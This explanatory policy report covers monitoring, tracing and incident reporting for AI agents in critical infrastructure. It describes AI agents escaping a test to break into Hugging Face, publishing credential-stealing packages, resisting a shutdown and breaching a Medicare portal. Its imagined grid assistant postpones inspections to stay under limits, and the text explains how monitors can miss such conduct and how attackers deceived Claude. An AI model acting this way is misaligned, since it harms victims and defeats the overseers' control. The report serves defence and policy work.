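Publicity can cause harm. Rumours of a cyberattack after the November outages led people in the United States and Britain to panic-buy generators and emergency supplies, according to a Guardian report relayed in *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026). A detailed public account can also help attackers, who now know that a flood of connection attempts disrupted the FAA's older equipment. These are reasons not to tell everyone at once, but an operator can still discover a problem, fix it and then decide how much to publish. Prompt, well-supported explanations might also prevent some rumours. After the previous nationwide ground stop, in 2023, people feared a cyberattack until the FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files.

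### When being unnoticed matters most

Going unnoticed adds the most danger when the harm is growing or waiting for a trigger, and when people's screens still look right. In November, air traffic controllers could tell that their radar and radio links were unreliable, so the FAA stopped departures and accepted thousands of cancellations. If the screens had shown plausible but false aircraft positions, the FAA would have had no reason to stop departures.

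Going unnoticed adds less harm in runaway trading than in most other cases, because the losses soon appear in the firm's accounts, although even 45 minutes can be too long. It adds much more when an AI system has altered a medication list or a relay setting, because staff who noticed the change could easily correct it before it hurt a patient or caused a blackout. Officers have only minutes to correct a false military warning, so they need a separate source of information ready before the crisis begins.

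## What would an operator have to monitor?

An operator would have to monitor which AI systems it has, what each one does, what data leaves the network, and whether the physical equipment is in the state its screens show. It would also need someone on duty with the authority to stop a system immediately. Every layer of monitoring misses something, so an operator needs several layers that do not all rely on the same records.

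### What official guidance asks for

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published principles for using AI in operational technology (OT). The agencies ask operators to list their AI components and anything that relies on them, log inputs and outputs, set limits for safe behaviour, and keep a way to run without AI. CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. It also warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

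The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies covers AI agents, mainly in IT. It recommends giving each agent a separate identity and minimal privileges, and requiring human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

CISA and four other US government bodies published a guide to "zero trust" in operational technology (OT) in April 2026. In a zero-trust network, a request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside, and defenders assume an intruder may already be there. The guide concerns OT security in general, but its advice applies to AI agents because they use the same accounts and connections as people and other software.

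All three documents are voluntary. CISA states this in the December principles, and the other two consist of recommendations. None contains figures on how many operators follow it, and there seem to be no public figures elsewhere. The Nozomi survey suggests that few do, since few of its respondents had formally reviewed which AI decisions could have physical effects.

Even a willing operator may struggle to apply the advice. Thapa and colleagues point out that high-level principles often lack instructions for logging evidence, escalating a decision or reversing a change while the plant keeps running. Many of the tools are still prototypes or come from ordinary office IT.

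### A list of every AI system

An operator's monitoring has to include AI features inside purchased products. CISA advises operators to require suppliers, by contract, to disclose these features and explain where the models run. Operators should also be able to switch the features off, and suppliers should warn them if an AI system turns out to give improper advice.

Software that monitors traffic on an operational technology (OT) network can find equipment missing from the operator's inventory. CISA warns that ordinary scanning, which sends test messages to each device, can knock an old controller offline. Monitoring traffic is safer, but it may miss isolated parts of the network, and finding a device does not show whether it contains AI.

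A list of registered agents is more useful if the operator enforces it. ASD's ACSC recommends denying access to any agent not on the list, which would expose an agent that somebody forgot to register. The list still doesn't cover a chatbot on an engineer's phone or show how a registered agent behaves.

### A separate identity for each agent

Each agent needs its own account and digital keys, so that its actions don't appear under a planner's name. OpenAI gave many of its research agents the same credentials for the package server, so those credentials alone could not show which agent had left a message. It stopped giving the shared credentials to new research runs after the outage in July.

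Narrow privileges limit the damage an agent can do and make some deviations obvious. If the grid company's maintenance assistant is only allowed to read technical documents and propose repair dates, an attempt to open payroll records is immediately suspicious. ASD's ACSC suggests separating agents that read information from those that make changes, and issuing credentials for important actions only when an agent needs them.

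SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written after the Hugging Face break-in, also recommends short-lived credentials. It advises defenders to watch for machine accounts "behaving like a very fast, very tireless human". Giving the agent a separate identity does not expose a harmful action that its account is allowed to take, or an attacker who sends the agent instructions in an email.

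### Logs the agent cannot change

A useful log records which tools the agent used, what information it retrieved, what it changed and who approved the change. If the agent changes a maintenance date, for example, the log should keep both the old and new dates so that staff can restore the old one.

ASD's ACSC recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. CISA advises operators to send records of privileged access out of the OT network without allowing control in the other direction. A data diode, hardware that lets data travel only one way, can enforce this, so an intruder who took over the log server could not use that link to reach the controllers.

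An operator should be able to afford to store a single agent's logs, but finding the important entries is harder. If an agent takes one action every ten seconds and each record is 100 kilobytes, a year of logs takes up about 315 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

Even an accurate log may show nothing wrong if every change was permitted. Investigators also should not rely on the agent's own summary of its work. ASD's ACSC recommends checking such reports against several independent monitoring systems.

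### Traffic leaving the network

CISA advises operators to track outgoing data by device and account, and to inspect what their staff and systems send to AI services. This monitoring can reveal unapproved AI tools on work computers, file theft, or an agent contacting an address it does not need. It might have caught the coding assistant that sent production passwords to an outside AI service.

Monitoring traffic at the network's boundary cannot detect harm that stays inside the network, such as a changed drug dose. It may also miss harmful traffic that goes through a permitted service, as happened when OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal server.

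### Comparison with normal behaviour

An operator can spot abnormal behaviour by learning what is usual and flagging departures from it. CISA considers this highly effective in OT because industrial systems change little from day to day. But the learning period must include every way the plant operates. A detector that learned only from summer data might flag a normal winter start-up as an attack.

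The other method is to write down what is allowed. A rule that a line and its backup must never be out of service together works from the first day, even if an agent has been trying to break it since installation. Such rules catch only problems that engineers anticipated, so the two methods complement each other.

Leo Simonovich argued in POWER that, before a crisis, operators need to know what is normal across both their digital and physical systems. Otherwise they may not be able to trace an anomaly or quickly confirm that their equipment is healthy.

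### Checking the physical equipment

A junction in a power grid stores no energy, so the power entering it should equal the power leaving, apart from small losses. Suppose one meter shows 100 MW entering and two others show 60 MW and 35 MW leaving:

100 − (60 + 35) = 5 MW

If the operator tolerates a gap of up to 2 MW, this raises an alarm.

The tolerance is there because no meter is perfect. Suppose each one is typically wrong by 0.5% of its reading, and the errors are independent. The typical error in the gap is then:

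√(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.175²) ≈ 0.61 MW

If the errors follow a bell curve, about one check in 1,000 will show a gap of more than 2 MW because of error alone. An operator who checks every minute would get one or two false alarms a day. Raising the tolerance to 3 MW would reduce this to about one false alarm every two years, but real gaps of between 2 and 3 MW would go unnoticed. The 5 MW gap exceeds both limits and is far too large to be due to chance.

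The alarm does not show which reading is wrong. Suppose a meter at the far end of the second line shows 39 MW, and the line normally loses about 1 MW. About 40 MW must have entered the line, so the 35 MW reading is probably wrong. An engineer would still have to find out whether the meter that gave that reading failed or something altered its data.

False readings can pass a consistency check if they agree with one another, so the operator needs some instruments that the agent cannot access. An independent meter needs its own sensor, connection and display. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against vibration, temperature or voltage readings, and against their own senses.

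Operators of other networks can make similar checks. A bank can compare its ledger with another bank's statement, a pharmacist can count the ampoules left in a cabinet, and a supply officer can check whether the engine parts are on the shelf.

Measurements like these reveal little about a change that has not yet had a physical effect, such as a bad relay setting. Engineers can find it by comparing the relay's settings with an approved copy that the agent cannot edit.

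### Authority to stop a system

Someone has to act on what the monitoring finds. OpenAI's staff investigated a real alert on 27 June and let the test continue. An incident plan should therefore name the people who may disconnect a system and say when they should do so, as CISA recommends. They should be able to act at any hour without first finding a senior manager.

The right response depends on what the affected system does. If an intruder has reached the network that protects workers from dangerous equipment, CISA suggests that shutting down may be safest. If the problem is confined to a disconnected engineering computer, the plant might keep running.

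Switching off an AI system that controls a process can be dangerous, so operators need to know beforehand whether conventional automation or a person will take over. This layer also cannot help with a problem that the other layers have not detected.

### How Hugging Face investigated its break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate an intrusion. The company says the monitoring system that caught it used a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise in security data.

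Hugging Face then had AI agents analyse its log of the attack. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimated that this took hours instead of days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction that covered about 17,600 actions.

The investigators needed to submit real attack commands and malicious code to an AI model, but the safeguards on commercial models blocked these requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials and attack data inside the company.

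Hugging Face recommends testing such a model and having it ready before an incident. It does not argue that commercial suppliers should remove their safeguards. The advice is sensible, but Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff and hardware to follow it. A rural hospital would probably need a specialist firm to do this.

The case shows that AI can help defenders, but not how well it would work elsewhere. Hugging Face published no false alarm rate and did not test how quickly people or simpler software would have found the intruder. The intruding agents had taken credentials and private code before the company stopped them. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

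### One day with the maintenance assistant

CISA's example of a well-monitored AI system is a predictive maintenance tool that can only read OT data. Software checks its predictions for unusual values, a log records its inputs and outputs, and operators see its performance on their normal screens. The grid company's assistant needs more monitoring because it can also change the maintenance schedule. The table shows an imaginary working day for the assistant.

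| Time | What the assistant does | What the log records | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Connects to the scheduling system | Its identity, software version and privileges | The version is not on the company's list, so the system refuses access |
| 07:10 | Reads repair tickets and notes on the grid's layout | The version and date of each document | A note is past its review date, so an engineer must confirm it first |
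| 09:20 | Proposes repairing line A on Thursday | The old date, new date and stated reason | Line A's backup is already out that morning, so a fixed rule rejects the date |
| 10:05 | Proposes Friday instead | The planner's decision, name and time | The planner does not approve, so the old date stays |
| 11:30 | Updates transformer inspection dates | Every old and new date | It tries to postpone more than five inspections, so its account becomes read-only |
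| 14:00 | Requests a manual from a supplier | The destination and amount of data sent | The address is not approved, so the firewall blocks the request |
| 15:45 | Lists line C as out of service | The status and where it came from | An independent meter shows 40 MW on the line, so the repair crew does not start |
| 17:00 | Summarises its changes | The summary, stored beside the separate log | The log contains a change that the summary omits, so the account stays closed until someone investigates |

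At 11:30 the assistant might try to reduce the number of overdue inspections by postponing 14 of them. The limit would stop it after five, and a planner could restore the old dates from the log. But if it postponed only four a day, it would stay within the limit all week. The company should therefore also compare the schedule with the number of inspections crews have carried out.

The 09:20 check depends on a correct list of which lines back each other up. If the list is wrong, either the rule or a planner using the same list may approve a dangerous date. The company would need engineers to check the list against the real grid.

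### Objections to this much monitoring

Cost is a serious problem for small operators. CISA says that using specialised inventory tools across an entire OT network may be too expensive, and suggests starting with the largest or most important parts. It also maintains Malcolm, a free tool for analysing network traffic, but a utility still needs someone to interpret the results. A hospital or utility that cannot afford to monitor an agent can reduce the cost by giving it read-only access or not installing it.

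More monitoring can also produce more alarms than staff can check. Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. A few actions are so clearly dangerous that blocking them automatically is better than adding another alert to a queue. Alarms for other actions should include what happened and what staff can do about it. Thapa and colleagues argue that a fast detector can still fail if its warnings give staff nothing they can act on.

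The technical guidance pays too little attention to employees' privacy. A log of questions to an AI service might reveal that a nurse asked about her own illness, and a manager could use security records to judge how quickly people work. An operator can log all activity on its AI agents' accounts while collecting less about staff. It can also restrict who reads the records, delete them after a fixed period, and tell employees what it collects. However, deleting records early can leave investigators without evidence of an old intrusion.

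Attackers can get in through monitoring software, as they did through SolarWinds' Orion. CISA recommends monitoring that adds no new points of failure and, where possible, runs on a separate network. A detector that only receives copies of traffic is much safer than one that can send commands to controllers, though it cannot stop an attack by itself.

An AI system that monitors another can make the same mistakes, especially if both use the same model. Thapa and colleagues also warn that several automated defences can reinforce a disturbance by reacting to one another.

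Hugging Face's experience is a good reason to use AI to sort large amounts of data. For the most dangerous actions, an operator should also have fixed rules, independent instruments and people who can check the evidence without first seeing the AI's conclusion.

### Containment, drills and manual operation

Thapa and colleagues argue that operators should measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until somebody confirms it is under control. This interval covers both dwell time and containment time, including the time spent checking the alert, understanding it, getting approval and acting.

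OpenAI's training incident of 20 September shows why an operator would have to monitor the whole period until shutdown. The alert and its acknowledgement took up to 18 minutes, and the failed shutdown added about 150 more. Halving the time before the alert would have saved less than 8 minutes, compared with about 75 from halving the shutdown delay.

A drill might reveal a problem with the shutdown process before an emergency does. CISA recommends reviewing incident plans at least every quarter and testing them at least once a year. A useful test would include a night shift, an absent manager and a shutdown button that does not work. Staff should time the drill until they have confirmed that the agent and any other agents it started have stopped.

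Operators also need to practise working without the AI system. The grid company could have its planners prepare a week's maintenance schedule by hand every few months. This would keep their skills fresh and might reveal mistakes in the assistant's usual work. Control-room staff could practise with the AI's recommendations switched off, using independent meters and telephone calls to crews.

Old equipment and paper procedures are only part of a manual fallback. CISA advises operators to keep backups of controllers' programs and settings, test restoring them, and have the necessary licensed software on site.

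Some services cannot run by hand for long. Bank staff could not process millions of card payments on paper, and a hospital using paper records can handle fewer patients. Those organisations need to decide in advance which services to keep running, which to suspend, and how long they can manage before people come to harm.

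## Could an AI agent be traced across organisations, and who must be told?

Organisations can sometimes trace an AI agent from one network to another, but usually only by comparing records that different companies hold. Several proposals would make this easier, though each has large gaps. Reporting laws in Europe and the United States mostly require reports to regulators. None of the main laws clearly requires a developer to warn a network's owner when the developer's agent has entered the network.

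### Why nobody sees the whole attack

Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's scheduling system and cancels appointments. The hospital can see the cancellations and the internet address they came from, which belongs to a cloud company. The cloud company knows who rented the computer and how much traffic it sent, but generally can't read encrypted traffic. The model's provider has the agent's instructions and the model's answers, but may not know that its customer had no right to enter the system.

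The hospital and the provider could try to match their records by time. Suppose the provider has a million active accounts, and each has a 1% chance of sending a request in any given five-second period. If the hospital supplies the times of *k* separate actions, the number of innocent accounts that match all of them by chance is about:

1,000,000 × 0.01^*k*

In this invented example, matching one action leaves about 10,000 innocent accounts, matching three leaves one, and matching four usually leaves none. The method works badly for a business account that runs agents all day, because that account would match every time. The hospital also has to know which provider to ask, and Hugging Face did not know this in July 2026.

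### Identifiers and signed requests

In the 2024 paper *Visibility into AI Agents*, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving agents identifiers that could show which model an agent uses and who operates it. A hospital could record an agent's identifier and ask about it later if something went wrong.

A dishonest agent could copy another's identifier, so engineers are adding digital signatures:

1. The agent's operator creates a secret key and publishes a matching public key.
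2. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request, including its destination and the time.
3. The website checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if someone has altered the request or reuses it after it expires.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a group in 2025 to standardise such signatures for automated visitors to websites. The same year, OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests. In February 2026 NIST proposed a project on identity standards for agents that work inside organisations.

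A valid signature shows who vouches for an agent, but not whether the agent has permission for what it is doing. Attackers can leave their requests unsigned, and a website that blocked all unsigned traffic would turn away most of its human visitors. An agent that escapes from a sandbox may reach the internet by a path that bypasses the signing software.

Csernatoni and Pawlak report that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. An identifier would therefore need to link each agent to its operator, as well as show which agent acted. A badly configured database also exposed 1.5 million of the digital keys that Moltbook's agents used to prove their identity. Identifiers that rely on signing keys would have a similar weakness, because anyone who steals a key can impersonate its owner.

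*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that governments require more reliable attribution of agents and specify what data developers must preserve. Preserving data matters because an identifier is useless to an investigator if the issuer has deleted the records linked to it.

### What a model's provider can detect

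An AI provider can connect attacks on many organisations because all the requests come to its computers. The best-known example is the espionage campaign by a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and disclosed it that November. The roughly 30 targets included financial institutions, government agencies, technology companies and chemical manufacturers, according to HSToday. The attackers had persuaded Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing.

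Anthropic banned the accounts and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Only a few of the attempted break-ins had succeeded. No target is publicly known to have reported the campaign first, and a target that noticed something odd would have had little reason to connect it with the attempts on 29 others.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, which other organisations can search for in their own logs. Without them, outsiders could not check Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work, or its conclusion that the Chinese state was responsible. Anthropic may have withheld some details for good reasons, such as protecting victims, but it also had a commercial interest in showing that its monitoring worked.

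The case is good evidence that a provider can detect an attack its targets have missed. It doesn't reliably show how often that happens, because nobody knows how many campaigns providers miss. Anthropic's monitoring did not prevent the later attacks on nine Mexican government agencies, in which the attackers also used Claude.

### Open models and self-hosted agents

Provider monitoring does not work when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, because the developer cannot see their requests or cut off their access.

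A company that hosts an open model can still see some of how it is used. APT28's tool, for example, sent requests to an open model through Hugging Face, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak. Hugging Face could in principle have examined those requests, but not if the hackers had downloaded the model and run it themselves.

The software that turns a model into an agent can be self-hosted too. Kurir's *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova*, which relays a Reuters report from November 2026, describes hackers linked to Kazakhstan who used Hermes, an open-source agent framework. The security company CloudSEK found that the hackers had obtained more than 2,000 documents related to Tajikistan's national security. Because the hackers ran the framework themselves, no agent company had a log of each step. The report did not name the model, so it is unclear whether a provider could have seen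 the requests.

Defenders also benefit from the privacy of self-hosted AI models, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its own break-in. A ban on self-hosting would take a useful tool away from victims, while attackers could keep the copies they already have.

### Checks by cloud companies

Attackers who host their own models still need computers, which many of them rent. In a 2023 paper for GovAI, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require providers of computing power to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe cloud, hosting and payment services as choke points. They want ways to detect suspicious use and clear legal authority to cut off hostile customers.

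Such checks could give investigators a name to start from, but attackers can use stolen identities, hijacked accounts or companies in countries that do not check. The amount of computing power a customer uses is also a weak warning sign, because running an agent takes far less than training a frontier model, which few customers can do unnoticed. The whole Cairn campaign used an estimated $5,000 in tokens, which would hardly stand out among a large cloud company's bills.

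### Decoy systems

Researchers can also set up decoy systems, called honeypots, and wait for agents to find them. A honeypot imitates a vulnerable computer but does no real work, so almost every attempt to break in comes from an attacker or a stray program.

In October 2024, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, started running decoys designed to identify AI agents. The decoys contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore. They also measured how quickly each visitor replied, because a person usually takes longer than a model to read and answer a message.

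By April 2025 the decoys had recorded more than 11 million attempts to get in. Palisade identified eight visitors as possible AI agents, about one per 1.4 million attempts, and confirmed two. The count predates the incidents of 2026 and is probably a poor guide to traffic now. It also leaves out agents that ignored the hidden instructions or never visited a decoy.

Decoys could be particularly useful inside a hospital or bank. Staff have no reason to open an invented patient's record, so an alert triggered by opening one is much less likely to be false than most alerts about unusual behaviour. But the alert would not show who ran the agent, and an agent that only changed real records would not trigger it.

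### Privacy and anonymity

All these methods can expose innocent people. A provider that searches for attackers may read a patient's questions about an illness or a lawyer's notes on a client. Matching records by time could identify someone who broke into a hospital's network, but it could also identify a whistleblower who used an AI system to contact a newspaper. If websites kept out agents by requiring every visitor to identify themselves, people could no longer read public information anonymously.

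One compromise is to give agents identifiers that do not reveal the operator's name, and let the issuer disclose that name only under a court order. This protects people only where courts are independent, and the issuer's list of names would attract thieves.

Another option is to require identification only when an agent logs in or tries to change something. This seems reasonable for a bank account or a medication list, but it would have missed the start of the Medicare breach, because the agent began at a public portal. Developers should therefore also record what their agents do on public sites, although the sites' owners do not need to know who every visitor is.

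Companies can face legal risks when they share security data. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reported in November that the law was due to expire in December.

### Who must report, and how fast

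Some reporting laws apply to AI developers and others to the organisations that run critical networks. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). US states have since added their own.

| Law | Who reports, and what | To whom | Deadline | In force |
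|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models: serious incidents | EU AI Office | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, including safety components in power and water supply: serious incidents | National authorities | Usually 15 days; two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Infrastructure duties postponed to 2 December 2027 |
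| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy and health: significant cyber incidents | National cybersecurity authorities or response teams | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report in a month | Due in national law by October 2024; some countries were late |
| EU DORA | Banks and other financial firms: major IT incidents | Financial regulators | Four hours after classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | January 2025 |
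| US CIRCIA | Organisations in 16 critical sectors: substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours for incidents; 24 hours for ransom payments | Not yet; likely early 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier AI developers: critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
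| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Frontier AI developers: critical safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours | Beginning of 2027 |

The reporting duties in CIRCIA, the 2022 US law for critical infrastructure, depend on a final rule from CISA. The agency estimated that its draft rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. It missed its target of September 2026 and sent the rule for White House review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the review was still under way on 10 November. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

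Under the draft rule, the 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when an organisation reasonably believes that an incident has happened. Deadlines under NIS2 and DORA also depend on when the organisation becomes aware of an incident. As with medical devices, no deadline starts if nobody notices the harm. An organisation that reports an intrusion on time may still not know that an AI system was responsible, so a regulator would have to connect its report with one from a developer.

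The military is largely outside these rules. The EU AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

### What counts as a reportable incident?

Developers also have reporting deadlines, but the legal definitions may exclude the kind of incident that happened in 2026. Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of certain fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

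*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the AI law research institute LawAI, explains why the Hugging Face attack may not count as a reportable incident. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission says that serious cybersecurity breaches also count, and OpenAI has signed a code of practice with the same rule. Neither the guidance nor the code is legally binding, but LawAI finds the Commission's reading persuasive because reporting is meant to tell regulators about serious risks.

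It is also unclear when the Act covers a model that is still being tested. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), nobody is sure which rule applies when a model escapes from a closed test into real systems.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU AI Office. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). But LawAI says OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A developer that fails to report when it should can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the threat is weak if the developer can plausibly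 argue that it had no duty to report.

The American state laws are narrower. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in essentially the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer may need a full investigation to decide whether that has happened, even though the report is supposed to prompt the investigation. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold.

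LawAI recommends that California require reports of events that are easier to recognise, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, even if nobody is hurt. This would produce more reports of minor events, but a state agency can sort through those much more easily than it can discover an attack a company never reports.

### The US task force

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The government did not process the applications.

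The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said developers must disclose incidents immediately. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a reporting process. The day after that meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. On 15 October, the task force also began a 120-day period for a wider report on AI, according to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*, so the report is due around 12 February 2027.

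On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical organisations to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, says officials asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. The account comes from an unnamed official. A month earlier, the task force had warned AI companies of unspecified consequences if they did not report.

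Protection from penalties could lead companies to report incidents they would otherwise hide. It could also excuse a company that ignored obvious risks, so the protection should cover prompt and honest reporting, not the negligence that caused the incident. A practical problem is that CISA, which would receive reports from critical infrastructure under CIRCIA, is not part of the White House AI task force (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

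In early December the task force met AI companies to discuss the voluntary accord they had signed in September. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Auditors might find incidents a company has missed, but hiring them does not oblige anyone to warn victims.

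### Would these laws have made OpenAI tell Australia sooner?

An AI agent probably could not be traced across organisations. OpenAI had documented the Medicare portal breach by 12 August 2026 and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The table shows when each developer deadline would have expired if it had applied and run from 12 August.

| Rule | Deadline | Days before OpenAI's email | Why it would not have ensured a warning |
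|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | Not yet in force; the breach probably did not meet the definition |
| EU code of practice, five days | 17 August | 24 | Voluntary, and the report goes to the EU AI Office |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 | The breach probably did not meet the definition, and the report goes to a state agency |

A regulator in California or Brussels might have passed the information on to Australia, but the choice would have been that regulator's. The EU can share confidential information with regulators outside the bloc if it has suitable agreements with them. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU AI Office about the breach.

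The laws for critical infrastructure would not have helped either, because they require the organisation that suffers an incident to report it, and Services Australia did not know it had suffered one.

A strict reporting deadline would not have prevented most of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, so a rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would still have allowed up to 57 days between the breach and the report. To shorten the time to discovery, a law would have to require developers to look for such incidents, as LawAI recommends for California.

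Australia is preparing its own rules. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes reporting as mandatory. However, the recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said national standards due by the end of the year would require companies to notify the government, but the deadline for notification is still unclear.

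Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it would support mandatory reporting in Australia. OpenAI's wish to gather more facts first was reasonable, since an early report may blame the wrong system or cause needless alarm. When preparing a full report immediately would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a short notice first and the full report later, and NIS2 already has staged reporting.

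For the Medicare breach, a short notice could have named the portal, given the date and said that OpenAI was still investigating. A law would need to require the company to send such a notice directly to the portal's owner as well as to a regulator. The notice would also need to go to a contact that somebody monitors day and night, unlike the inbox that received OpenAI's email.
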